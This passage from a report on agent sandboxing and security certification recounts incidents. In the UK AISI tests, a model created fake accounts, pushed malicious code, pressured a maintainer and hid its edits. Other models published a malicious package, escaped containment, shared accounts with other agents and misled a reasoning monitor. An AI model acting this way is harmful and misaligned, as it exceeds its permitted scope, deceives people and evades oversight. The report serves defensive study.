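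No row contains enough information to catch every such leak. CaMeL's labels add some of the missing information by tracking where text came from, but only for data that passes through its interpreter. An egress filter that scanned for keys would catch an unencoded key but miss one that the agent had encoded. The site could recognise some common types of key, but only after the key had left the sandbox.

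### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI's test involved cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent practises attacks, often to retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, using virtual machines to separate the agents from AISI's other systems. They deliberately gave the agents internet access. They also switched off the filters that AI developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, in order to measure the models' full abilities.

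In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent researched the maintainers of a public GitHub project, then submitted malicious code to it. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

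The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

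### What AISI had allowed

None of the agents escaped or tried to escape the sandbox, and none attacked AISI's own systems. All 19 actions used the internet connection AISI had provided, so the virtual machines' isolation worked as configured.

Besides the connection, the agent used GitHub accounts that AISI hadn't provided. It created them itself, and used Tor to get around some of the network restrictions it met on GitHub. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's activity broke the site's terms of service. The controls the agent bypassed belonged to GitHub, so no evaluation of AISI's sandbox would have covered them.

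One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. Even a noninterference proof for the agents' virtual machines would not have ruled this out, because AISI's network policy let every agent read from and write to the same public website.

AISI had intended the connection for downloading tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its limits. Agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

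A filter that allowed only the necessary downloads would have blocked most of the attack. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its cyber ranges. These controls may be awkward to set up because many security tools are hosted on GitHub. To let an agent download from GitHub without posting to it, a filter would have to decrypt the traffic and distinguish the two kinds of request.

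### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers tested whether the agent would have stopped if it had had clearer evidence that the maintainer was real (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary so that the text fits in the model's context. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then replayed the incident from that point for up to 50 turns, using a simulator with no internet access to make up the results of the agent's tool calls. In separate runs, they stopped the agent and asked it about the maintainer directly.

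With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. Even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit instruction worked most of the time, unlike the facts alone. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put such a rule in the system or user prompt, where it might work better than in a summary. Even so, a control that fails in 3 of 25 attempts is a poor substitute for a network rule.

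The agent often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, although many real developers keep such files. All the reasons that the researchers classed as clearly invalid pointed towards a simulated maintainer. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' own accounts of their thinking, which they could not verify.

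The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a cybersecurity challenge.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
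| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, but the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

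The models' reasons for stopping may matter more to sandbox designers than the rates. Opus 5 and several other models mostly stopped because they judged the attack harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. Many of those obstacles are absent on a developer's laptop, where the owner is usually already logged in to GitHub. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave there.

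### A connection that nobody meant to leave open

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic had several similar incidents in which the access was a mistake, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out this difference. A later Anthropic assessment describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Every prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

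In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model also broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it identified them as real.

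Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the incidents because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Anthropic then rebuilt parts of these incidents as simulations. In one, the only solution to the challenge lay outside its stated scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In other simulations, the model couldn't complete its task without probing or breaking its sandbox, and Mythos 5 was again the most willing to leave. These results measure how often a model probes or tries to cross a boundary, so they can't establish whether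 a particular boundary would hold. But they suggest that anyone evaluating a sandbox should treat the agent as a possible attacker, even when no outsider has planted instructions.

The same assessment tested whether monitoring would have caught the incidents. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A network filter doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

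OpenAI's incident in September was closer to an escape. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an internal research model gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026 through a gap it found in the network filtering around a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a new central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

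It was the company's second pause in two months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI has since used its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. It is better for the company to find these weaknesses itself, but they are a reminder that even a micro-VM's boundary can fail against a capable agent.

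### Four kinds of failure

These incidents have different causes, and an evaluation of isolation would help with only some of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Could an evaluation of isolation detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken isolation | Code gets past a limit that the boundary should enforce | Kernel exploit in Red Hat's OpenShell-only pod | Yes, if it covers the flawed component |
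| Wrong configuration | The settings allow something the operator meant to forbid | Anthropic's tests with the internet connection left open | Only if it covers the settings in use |
| Excess permission | The operator knowingly grants more access than the task needs | Unrestricted internet access in AISI's test | No |
| Misuse of proper permission | The agent uses access that it needs for a harmful purpose | A password sent in a permitted search, as in the PocketFlow example | No |

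Laboratories and proofs are designed to rule out broken isolation, but a laboratory can easily miss a flaw. The flaw Red Hat used had been in the Linux kernel for nine years before anyone found it. The scope of the evaluation also matters. OpenShell enforced its own rules during the exploit, but the kernel beneath it failed, so a certificate that assumed a sound kernel would still have been accurate.

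A laboratory rarely sees a particular customer's settings, so a check at the start of each run would have been more useful in Anthropic's case. A script inside the sandbox could have tried to reach an outside address and stopped the run if it connected. OpenAI's filtering gap is harder to classify, because it was a configuration error if the filter's rules left out a route, but broken isolation if the filter failed to apply its rules. A simple connection test might have missed the gap either way, because the filter was presumably blocking the obvious routes.

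Identifying excess permission requires comparing the access with the task, and there is no reason for a hypervisor's security target to include that comparison. Someone who knew that AISI's agents needed the internet only for tools could have questioned the open connection before the first run. Red Hat's micro-VM had the same problem, since its agent needed to reach one server but could also reach the attacker's. It is not always clear in advance how much access is excessive. AISI also wanted its test to reflect what a skilled human attacker could do, and such an attacker would have access to the whole internet.

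Tighter permissions don't help with the last kind of failure, because the agent needs the access to do its job. Suppose the date-parser agent may change one file and send the result to one branch of the project. If it follows an injected instruction to hide a back door in the fix, it edits the same file, uses the same token and contacts the same server as it would for an honest repair. Only the code differs, so someone or something has to examine the change before the project accepts it. The maintainer on GitHub did that in July and rejected the code.

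## Which evaluation rules apply to agent runtimes

Google and AWS acted voluntarily when Google had pKVM certified and AWS verified its isolation engine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, will soon make security requirements compulsory for most hardware and software sold in the European Union that connects to a device or network. The Act has no category for agent runtimes, so how it treats each one depends on what the product mainly does.

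### How the Cyber Resilience Act sorts products

The Act puts most products in a default tier. It applies stricter procedures to "important" products, which it divides into class I and class II, and to "critical" ones. A product's core functionality determines its tier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category, and Article 32 of the Act sets out who must check that a product conforms.

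| Tier | Examples | Who checks conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything not listed elsewhere | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies a recognised standard; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Hypervisors, container runtimes, firewalls | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, hardware security modules | An outside body, or a certification scheme if the Commission makes one compulsory |

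Makers of open-source products in the two important classes can check their own work if they publish the technical documentation.

The Commission's descriptions mention AI agents only once, in "browsers with AI agent integration", which are in class I because they are browsers. The EU's separate AI Act has no category for agents either. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act leaves "agent" undefined because its drafters wanted to regulate AI systems rather than particular designs.

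The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw in a coding agent's file tool. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

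It is less clear whether a successful prompt injection would trigger the same duty. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover prompt injection. But a maker could argue that the weakness lies in the model, which another company may supply.

### An agent sold alone, and one sold with a container runtime

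The core function of a coding agent's runtime is to turn a model's output into actions, and no listed category describes that. The date-parser agent, sold as a program to install on a laptop, therefore almost certainly falls in the default tier, and the company selling it can assess it without an outside body. This holds even if Li and colleagues are right that agents do an operating system's work, because the Commission's description of an operating system requires an abstract interface to the underlying hardware, and an agent runtime normally leaves that to Windows, macOS or Linux.

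The company might bundle a container runtime with the agent so that generated code runs in containers. Container runtimes sold as products are in class II, but under the Commission's regulation, classification depends on the product as a whole. The regulation gives the example of a news app, which doesn't have to follow the procedure for browsers just because it embeds one. By the same reasoning, the agent stays in the default tier. The company must still show that the whole product is secure, taking the container runtime into account where appropriate, but nobody outside the company has to check this.

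Oddly, the same container runtime needs an outside assessment when a company sells it separately, but not when it comes bundled in an agent that constantly runs untrusted code. The rule is practical because almost every large program contains something from the list, and assessing them all as firewalls or browsers would be unworkable. Customers can partly compensate by asking whether the bundled component is also sold separately and has passed its own assessment.

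The table applies the same test to other arrangements. The classifications are inferences from the legal text, not official rulings.

| Product | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, sold alone | Default tier | No category matches its core function |
| Coding agent with a bundled container runtime | Default tier | The container runtime is a component |
| Container platform with an added agent | Class II | An extra function doesn't change the core one |
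| Micro-VM sandbox sold for running agents | Class II | It creates and manages virtual machines |
| Agent used only through a website | Usually outside the Act | The user never receives the software |

A product like Microsoft's MXC is harder to classify. The Commission describes a container as a package containing software and everything it depends on, whereas MXC's default process container restricts a program that uses the host's own files. A maker could reasonably argue that this isn't a container runtime. MXC's virtual machine options look more like class II, but MXC is a library for other developers to build into their products. It is also open source, and the Act covers open-source components meant for other manufacturers' products only if the original maker earns money from them.

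Software that runs remotely, such as a hosted agent, isn't a product under the Act if the user merely accesses it, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission published in July 2026. Remote processing does count as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's maker designed it or had it designed. An installed agent's own cloud server would therefore usually count as part of the agent, but a language model that another company developed and runs would not, even though the agent can do nothing without it.

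Cloud isolation mostly falls under other rules too. AWS's customers rent instances and never receive a copy of the Nitro Isolation Engine, so the engine is probably not a product under the Act. Larger cloud providers must follow NIS2, the EU's network security directive, which regulates how an organisation manages risk.

Frequent updates could also be a problem, because a product that undergoes a "substantial modification" may need a new conformity assessment under the Act. Ordinary security fixes usually don't qualify, but Addleshaw Goddard lists materially altered data flows and new externally reachable interfaces among the changes that might, if the original risk assessment didn't foresee them. An update that lets a coding agent read the user's mail might well qualify. For products in the default tier, the maker would carry out the new assessment itself.

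### Standards that leave agents out

The Act states what manufacturers must achieve but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

The first standard to support the Act came out on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, and more than 30 standards are in preparation. The announcement doesn't mention the standard being cited in the Official Journal. A week earlier, the Official Journal had not cited any standard for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026).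 The guide also reports that 17 drafts for particular types of product had finished public consultation and were waiting for a formal vote.

None of the 17 covers default-tier products, so the maker of a coding agent will have to rely on the general standards. These will probably help with matters such as risk assessment and vulnerability handling, but are unlikely to settle whether an agent may contact any website or only those on a list.

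The most relevant draft standard for the layer beneath an agent is EN 304 635, on hypervisors and container runtimes, from the European standards body ETSI. The April draft (ETSI, 2026) lists requirements for isolating virtual machines and containers, separating networks, protecting the management system and verifying the software that starts the machine. It grades these requirements as Basic, Elevated or Advanced according to risk. Each requirement has a matching assessment procedure, which should make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

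But the draft's scope includes the sentence "Any usage of AI agents is out of scope of the present document," which remains in ETSI's *prEN 304 635 V1.0.1*, the version for public consultation. This could exclude either agents that help to manage a hypervisor or hypervisors that host agents. The first reading is more natural, since a hypervisor isolates a virtual machine in the same way whatever runs inside. Under the second, micro-VMs sold specifically for agents might not get the presumption of conformity for their main use. ETSI could clarify this with a few more words before the final version.

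ETSI has also published TS 104 033, a specification for AI computing platforms, which host the training and running of models (ETSI, 2026). If a coding agent's model runs on such a platform in a data centre while its commands run on a developer's laptop, as may happen, the specification covers only the platform.

### EUCC's two levels

A certificate could eventually help a hypervisor maker meet the Act's requirements. The Commission set up the EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482. For class II products, the Act accepts a certificate at level "substantial" or above from a European scheme, once the Commission has specified which schemes qualify.

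EUCC has two assurance levels, and they follow the AVA_VAN scale:

- "substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2;
- "high" covers AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

The EUCC labels "substantial" and "high" are coarse. A product can be rated "substantial" when its evaluators mainly searched for publicly known weaknesses, and "high" covers products tested against anything from an Enhanced-Basic attacker to the strongest attacker on the scale. A buyer of an agent sandbox therefore also needs to know its AVA_VAN level. EUCC restricts AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 mainly to technical domains with agreed evaluation methods, such as smartcards, and to products with a suitable protection profile. Other products need an exceptional justification, so a new kind of agent sandbox could be hard to certify at the top grade even if its isolation is very strong.

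An EUCC certificate normally lasts at most five years. The holder has to watch for new vulnerabilities during that time and analyse their effect on the product, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### Does a certificate go out of date?

A five-year certificate can be out of date for most of its term if the product changes every month. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, raised this problem in a November 2026 interview, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026). She said that a certification document describes the product at one point in the past, so it can't include what researchers have found or developers have changed since. A buyer also can't tell from that document alone whether the certificate is still active.

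The interview cites a 2024 analysis by her group, which also runs the sec-certs database. The group used software to match certified products with entries in a public vulnerability database. Excluding smartcards, about six in ten of the matched vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date.

This figure is a share of vulnerabilities, so it doesn't mean that six in ten certified products were flawed. It also doesn't mean that laboratories missed all those flaws, because some may have been outside the target of evaluation or may have needed a stronger attacker than the evaluation assumed. Automatic matching can also pair a product with the wrong entry. The figure still supports Bakhtina's practical point, since a buyer who reads only the certification documents will find no record of most of the relevant vulnerabilities.

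She advises buyers to spend the first hour finding the exact product and version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and anything the document lists as out of scope. For an agent sandbox, the configuration and the exclusions would probably reveal most of the problems.

Defenders of certification can reply that the schemes already have procedures for product changes. Under EUCC, a certificate holder that changes its product describes how the change affects security. If the certification body considers the change minor, it can extend the certificate to the new version through maintenance. A major change requires re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse earlier results and focus on what changed. A holder can also request a reassessment of an unchanged product to check whether it still resists current attacks.

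Urgent fixes have a faster route, provided that the laboratory examined the maker's patching process during the original evaluation. The rules of 2024 distinguish three cases, which would apply to an agent sandbox roughly as follows:

| Patch | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the target of evaluation | New colours in the settings window | The holder reports it, and the certificate doesn't change |
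| Makes a minor change agreed in advance | Updated list of blocked system calls | The laboratory reviews it, and the certification body updates the certificate |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Fix for an escape from the sandbox | The holder can release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product |

The third case matters most because otherwise customers might have to choose between a certified sandbox with a known escape and a safe one without a certificate. The European Commission amended the scheme, including its rules on keeping certificates up to date, in December 2025, so applicants should use the amended text.

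Certificate maintenance suits a small hypervisor with occasional updates, but it is much less suitable for an agent runtime whose developers add tools every week. Many of those changes would affect what the agent can reach and so count as major. The most workable arrangement is probably to certify only the isolation layer, which changes slowly, although the certificate then stays current only because it excludes the runtime.

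### No protection profile for agents

Nobody appears to have published a Common Criteria protection profile for agent runtimes. Without one, each maker that wants a certificate has to write its own security claims, and the claims certified for two runtimes might have almost nothing in common.

Makers of agent runtimes could use a profile written for a related type of product. NIAP, the American scheme, has profiles for virtualization, general-purpose operating systems and application software. An agent runtime could plausibly qualify as an application. The laboratory would then check things like how the program stores credentials, encrypts its connections and receives updates, but it would have no reason to check whether an instruction in a README file can make the agent upload those credentials.

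Writing a suitable profile would be difficult but possible. It would need to cover at least two attackers, one who runs code inside the sandbox and one who only supplies text. The laboratory could test a rule such as "the agent contacts no address outside its list" much as it tests a firewall. A rule such as "the agent follows only the user's instructions" would be much harder to test, because nobody can specify the correct behaviour for every text the agent might read, and a new model could change the result.

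### NIST's agent work and AIUC-1

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative promotes industry standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on agent security and identity. It doesn't examine products, so it doesn't test their isolation or certify them.

NIST's control overlays are closer to something an assessor could use. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. An organisation would use them to choose its controls and then check that they are in place.

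The catalogue does include a control on "process isolation", but it may be weaker than its name suggests. It requires a separate execution domain for each process, which any modern operating system provides. An agent on the lowest level of the isolation ladder, with full access to the user's files, could satisfy it. Other controls, on least privilege and network boundaries, would do more to limit such an agent. None of these controls specifies how strong an attacker the isolation must withstand, whereas AVA_VAN does.

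AIUC-1 is a private certificate designed for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, make unsafe tool calls or misbehave in other ways. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter.

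AIUC-1 therefore covers several things that Common Criteria laboratories normally leave out. Testing an agent with a malicious email is much closer to the attack on the mail assistant than examining page tables, and quarterly testing suits a product whose model keeps changing. But AIUC-1 doesn't evaluate isolation. It calls for companies to limit the systems an agent can access, but doesn't require a laboratory to spend months attacking the hypervisor or kernel underneath. An agent that refused every hostile prompt in the tests might still run generated code that could escape its container through a kernel exploit.

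Insurance gives the company behind AIUC-1 some reason to care whether certified agents fail, which a laboratory paid only by the applicant lacks. It also gives the company a reason to focus on failures that lead to claims, which may not include a sandbox escape that nobody notices.

### Proposals for grading agents

Researchers have proposed several scales of their own in 2026. These scales measure different things, so a high grade on one cannot substitute for a high grade on another.

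#### Credentials bound to hardware

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) starts with the keys and tokens that coding agents find on a developer's machine. In a 2025 attack, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, partly by getting locally installed AI tools to search for them. Anyone who copies such a credential can use it from another computer.

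Ganesan's design gives the agent something like a passkey, a hardware-held key used in place of a password. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent. A person first signs a "mandate" that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when its authority expires, and which actions need fresh approval. The runtime takes each service's address from the live connection, so the model can't supply a false one.

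The design grades how well the hardware and software protect the keys. At AL0, the keys are kept in software. At AL1, they are in a platform's key store without hardware isolation. At AL2, dedicated hardware holds the keys, but the host's software is not isolated. At AL3, a protected environment holds the keys and also isolates the agent's code, and the service can check cryptographic evidence of what is running there.

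That evidence partly answers Bakhtina's objection, because it describes the current system rather than the one a laboratory received two years ago. It can confirm that the expected software started, but not that the software is free of flaws. Like pKVM's, AL3's isolation mainly protects the agent from its host, so a company worried about hostile generated code would still need a sandbox.

The authenticator signs only for programs it can trace back to an agent it launched. This should stop unrelated malware, but a malicious package the agent installs would run as the agent's descendant and might pass the check. The mandate would then be the main limit on what the package could do, and Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker can still misuse any service the mandate allows. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

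#### Permission for one exact action

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a conformance profile called EBL-Core for the last point at which a system can still refuse an agent's action. Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier €4,000. Under the profile, the decision works like this:

1. The agent submits the complete payment, including the amount and the account number.
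2. The system checks it against a record of what the user intended and against two policies. The company's day-to-day policy can add conditions to the root policy but can't weaken it.
3. Every piece of required evidence, such as a manager's approval, must be valid. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence doesn't count.
4. If the payment passes, the system records the decision together with the reasoning behind it, which separate software can verify.
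5. It can then issue a grant that works once, for that payment only.

If an attacker changes the account number after the manager approves the payment, the grant no longer matches the payment and the system refuses the payment. This is a much stricter form of per-action approval, because the approval covers exact values instead of a general description.

Wu and colleagues built a small version for money transfers, which gave the specified result in all 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, they also sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence that the single-use rule works in their program, but one program for one kind of action can't establish that independent implementations would give the same results.

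The profile does not test isolation. Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude effect exclusivity, the claim that every action passes through the check. If the agent also has the bank password and a shell, it can pay the supplier or anyone else without requesting a grant.

#### Four levels for agent skills

A "skill" is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job, such as preparing invoices. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives each skill one of four verification levels, which determine how often a person must approve its actions:

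- **UNVERIFIED** is the default, and a person must approve every irreversible action.
- **DECLARED** means the skill has a signed statement of the capabilities it needs.
- **TESTED** means it has also passed a set of adversarial tests.
- **FORMAL** means a tool has produced a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities.

The operator sets the level before the runtime starts, and the runtime can't raise it during a session. Otherwise, an injected instruction might cause the agent to promote a malicious skill. For similar reasons, the paper recommends fixed levels over a continuous trust score, which an agent could try to raise gradually.

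The weak point is the DECLARED level. According to the companion paper, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), the runtime can start asking for approval less often at this level, before anyone has tested the skill's behaviour. A signature identifies who made the declaration, but an honest author can still be wrong about what a script does.

FORMAL has a different difficulty. A skill's text is fixed, but the model that reads it may respond differently each time, so a proof about the scripts alone would leave out much of what the agent does. PocketFlow's proof dealt with this by allowing the model to request anything and checking each request. Even then, the guarantee is only as narrow as the declared capabilities. A skill that is allowed to send email to anyone could have a valid proof and still forward the whole inbox.

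These proposals use the word "formal" inconsistently. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) also has four levels, L0 to L3, and calls the highest "formally verified". But it assigns them from a trust score that can decay over time, and a skill reaches L3 at 0.75 out of 1. The top level reflects automated analysis of the code as well as the skill's origin, community standing and record. Those are sensible things for a buyer to consider, but they make "formally verified" depend partly on reputation, which is not part of a mathematical proof.

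*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) avoids that confusion by grading the method itself. Its levels run from V1, simulation, to V5, theorem proving. V4 is a proof that covers only runs up to a set length, and V5 removes that limit. V3, however, is a monitor that enforces rules while the agent runs, so it is a safeguard rather than evidence gathered beforehand. A company might well want both V3 and V5, using the monitor to check the agent and a proof to show that the monitor works.

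## One coding agent assessed layer by layer

No certificate, proof or grading scale covers everything from an agent's processor to its model, so a company has to assemble the evidence one layer at a time. Suppose a company leaves the date-parser agent to work overnight, with nobody approving its actions. The agent has a shell and a token that can write to all the company's repositories. Sandbox software limits its network connections to the model's server, a code-hosting site and a public package registry. The agent runs in a Firecracker micro-VM, which the company has set up as a Nitro Sandbox beside a Graviton5 instance, so AWS's isolation engine helps separate it from other customers.

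The missing approvals matter a great deal. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 23 tasks with malicious material planted around the work. In the two tasks about approvals, 95.6% of the checks for harmful effects found one when the agents could act freely, compared with 29.2% when a reviewer handled their permission requests. The reviewer was a second AI model, so a person might do better or worse. The reviewer also interfered with legitimate work, since the agents passed 77.1% of the checks on their real task with it and 95.4% without it. A company that wants the job finished by morning therefore has a good reason to drop approvals, and the other layers then have to make up for their absence.

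### The evidence for each layer

The table gives the strongest evidence for each layer, including evidence about software that this particular agent doesn't use.

| Layer | Strongest evidence available | Assumed attacker | Main assumption | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AWS's rules for allocating cores and caches | Another customer who measures timing on the same server | The processor works as specified | Chip faults, leaks through shared last-level cache |
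| Hypervisor | Machine-checked proof of the Nitro Isolation Engine | Another virtual machine, or the rest of the hypervisor | Correct hardware and Rust compiler | Timing, device management, access the guest already has |
| Guest kernel | Common Criteria certificate, at EAL1 under the US profile | Someone on the network, or a compromised program | A trustworthy platform and a user who isn't hostile | Kernel flaws that nobody has published |
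| Sandbox policy | Benchmark of six coding agents | Someone who plants instructions in files or tools | The right settings are on, and no other route leads to the same effect | Misuse of an allowed address or command |
| Agent framework | Machine-checked proof of PocketFlow | A model that may request any action | Every outside effect passes through the framework | What a shell command does, what permitted text means |
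| Model | Attack tests and simulations | Whoever designed the test attacks | Behaviour in tests carries over to real work | New attacks, harmful choices that look reasonable |

The hardware evidence is a vendor's account of its own design. On some instance sizes, AWS lets different customers use the same parts of the last-level cache, though not at the same time. A customer can check the cache layout from inside an instance, or pay for a dedicated host with no other customers on it. NIAP began drafting requirements for processors and firmware in its *General-Purpose Computing Platform Protection Profile* (2020), but the draft provides no evidence about any specific chip.

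The guest kernel is weaker than the hypervisor beneath it. seL4 has strong proofs on 64-bit Arm, but the agent's compilers and package manager need an ordinary system such as Linux. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) considers a compromised program that sends malicious input to the kernel, as a bad package installed by an agent might. However, the sec-certs database entry *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* lists the profile at only EAL1. Some Linux distributions have earned EAL4 under other profiles, but that level still assumes an attacker with only Enhanced-Basic attack potential.

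The profile also assumes that the user isn't hostile, but it does cover malicious software acting as the user. It doesn't discuss agents. An agent that follows planted instructions is closer to malicious software than to a well-meaning user, so the company should rely on the kernel's limits on programs rather than on the agent to behave safely.

For the upper layers, *Containment Verification* ranks methods by the strongest claim they can support. Attack tests and monitoring support claims only about situations someone has tried. Safety training can at best support claims about a range of expected inputs, whereas a proof about the framework covers every action the model could request. The paper puts sandboxes in the weakest group because their makers audit them instead of proving them correct. This reason applies to Firecracker, which the paper names, but not to the isolation engine on a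 Graviton5 machine.

### When one guarantee supports another

The evidence for each layer shows that a guarantee holds if an assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent whose contract guarantees that it refunds only up to the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. If the service supplies a false limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

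Now take two layers. The lower one proves that A₁ implies G₁, and the one above proves that A₂ implies G₂. If G₁ also implies A₂, the two results join:

A₁ implies both G₁ and G₂.

The company then only has to check A₁. More often, the lower layer supplies part of A₂ and leaves a remainder, Q. The result is then weaker:

A₁ and Q together imply both G₁ and G₂.

Q doesn't disappear because both layers have proofs. Some other layer has to supply it, or the company has to take it on trust.

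*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) states the rule more generally. It treats A and G as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete history of the system. By convention, each G includes every history in which its own A fails. Together, the layers guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ under this assumption:

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

A history satisfies the combined assumption if it meets both layers' assumptions or if the layers' guarantees rule it out. If G₁ rules out every history that meets A₁ but not A₂, nobody has to check A₂ separately. An operation called the quotient works backwards from the guarantee a company wants and a layer it already has to find the least demanding contract that the missing layer must meet.

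#### A link that holds

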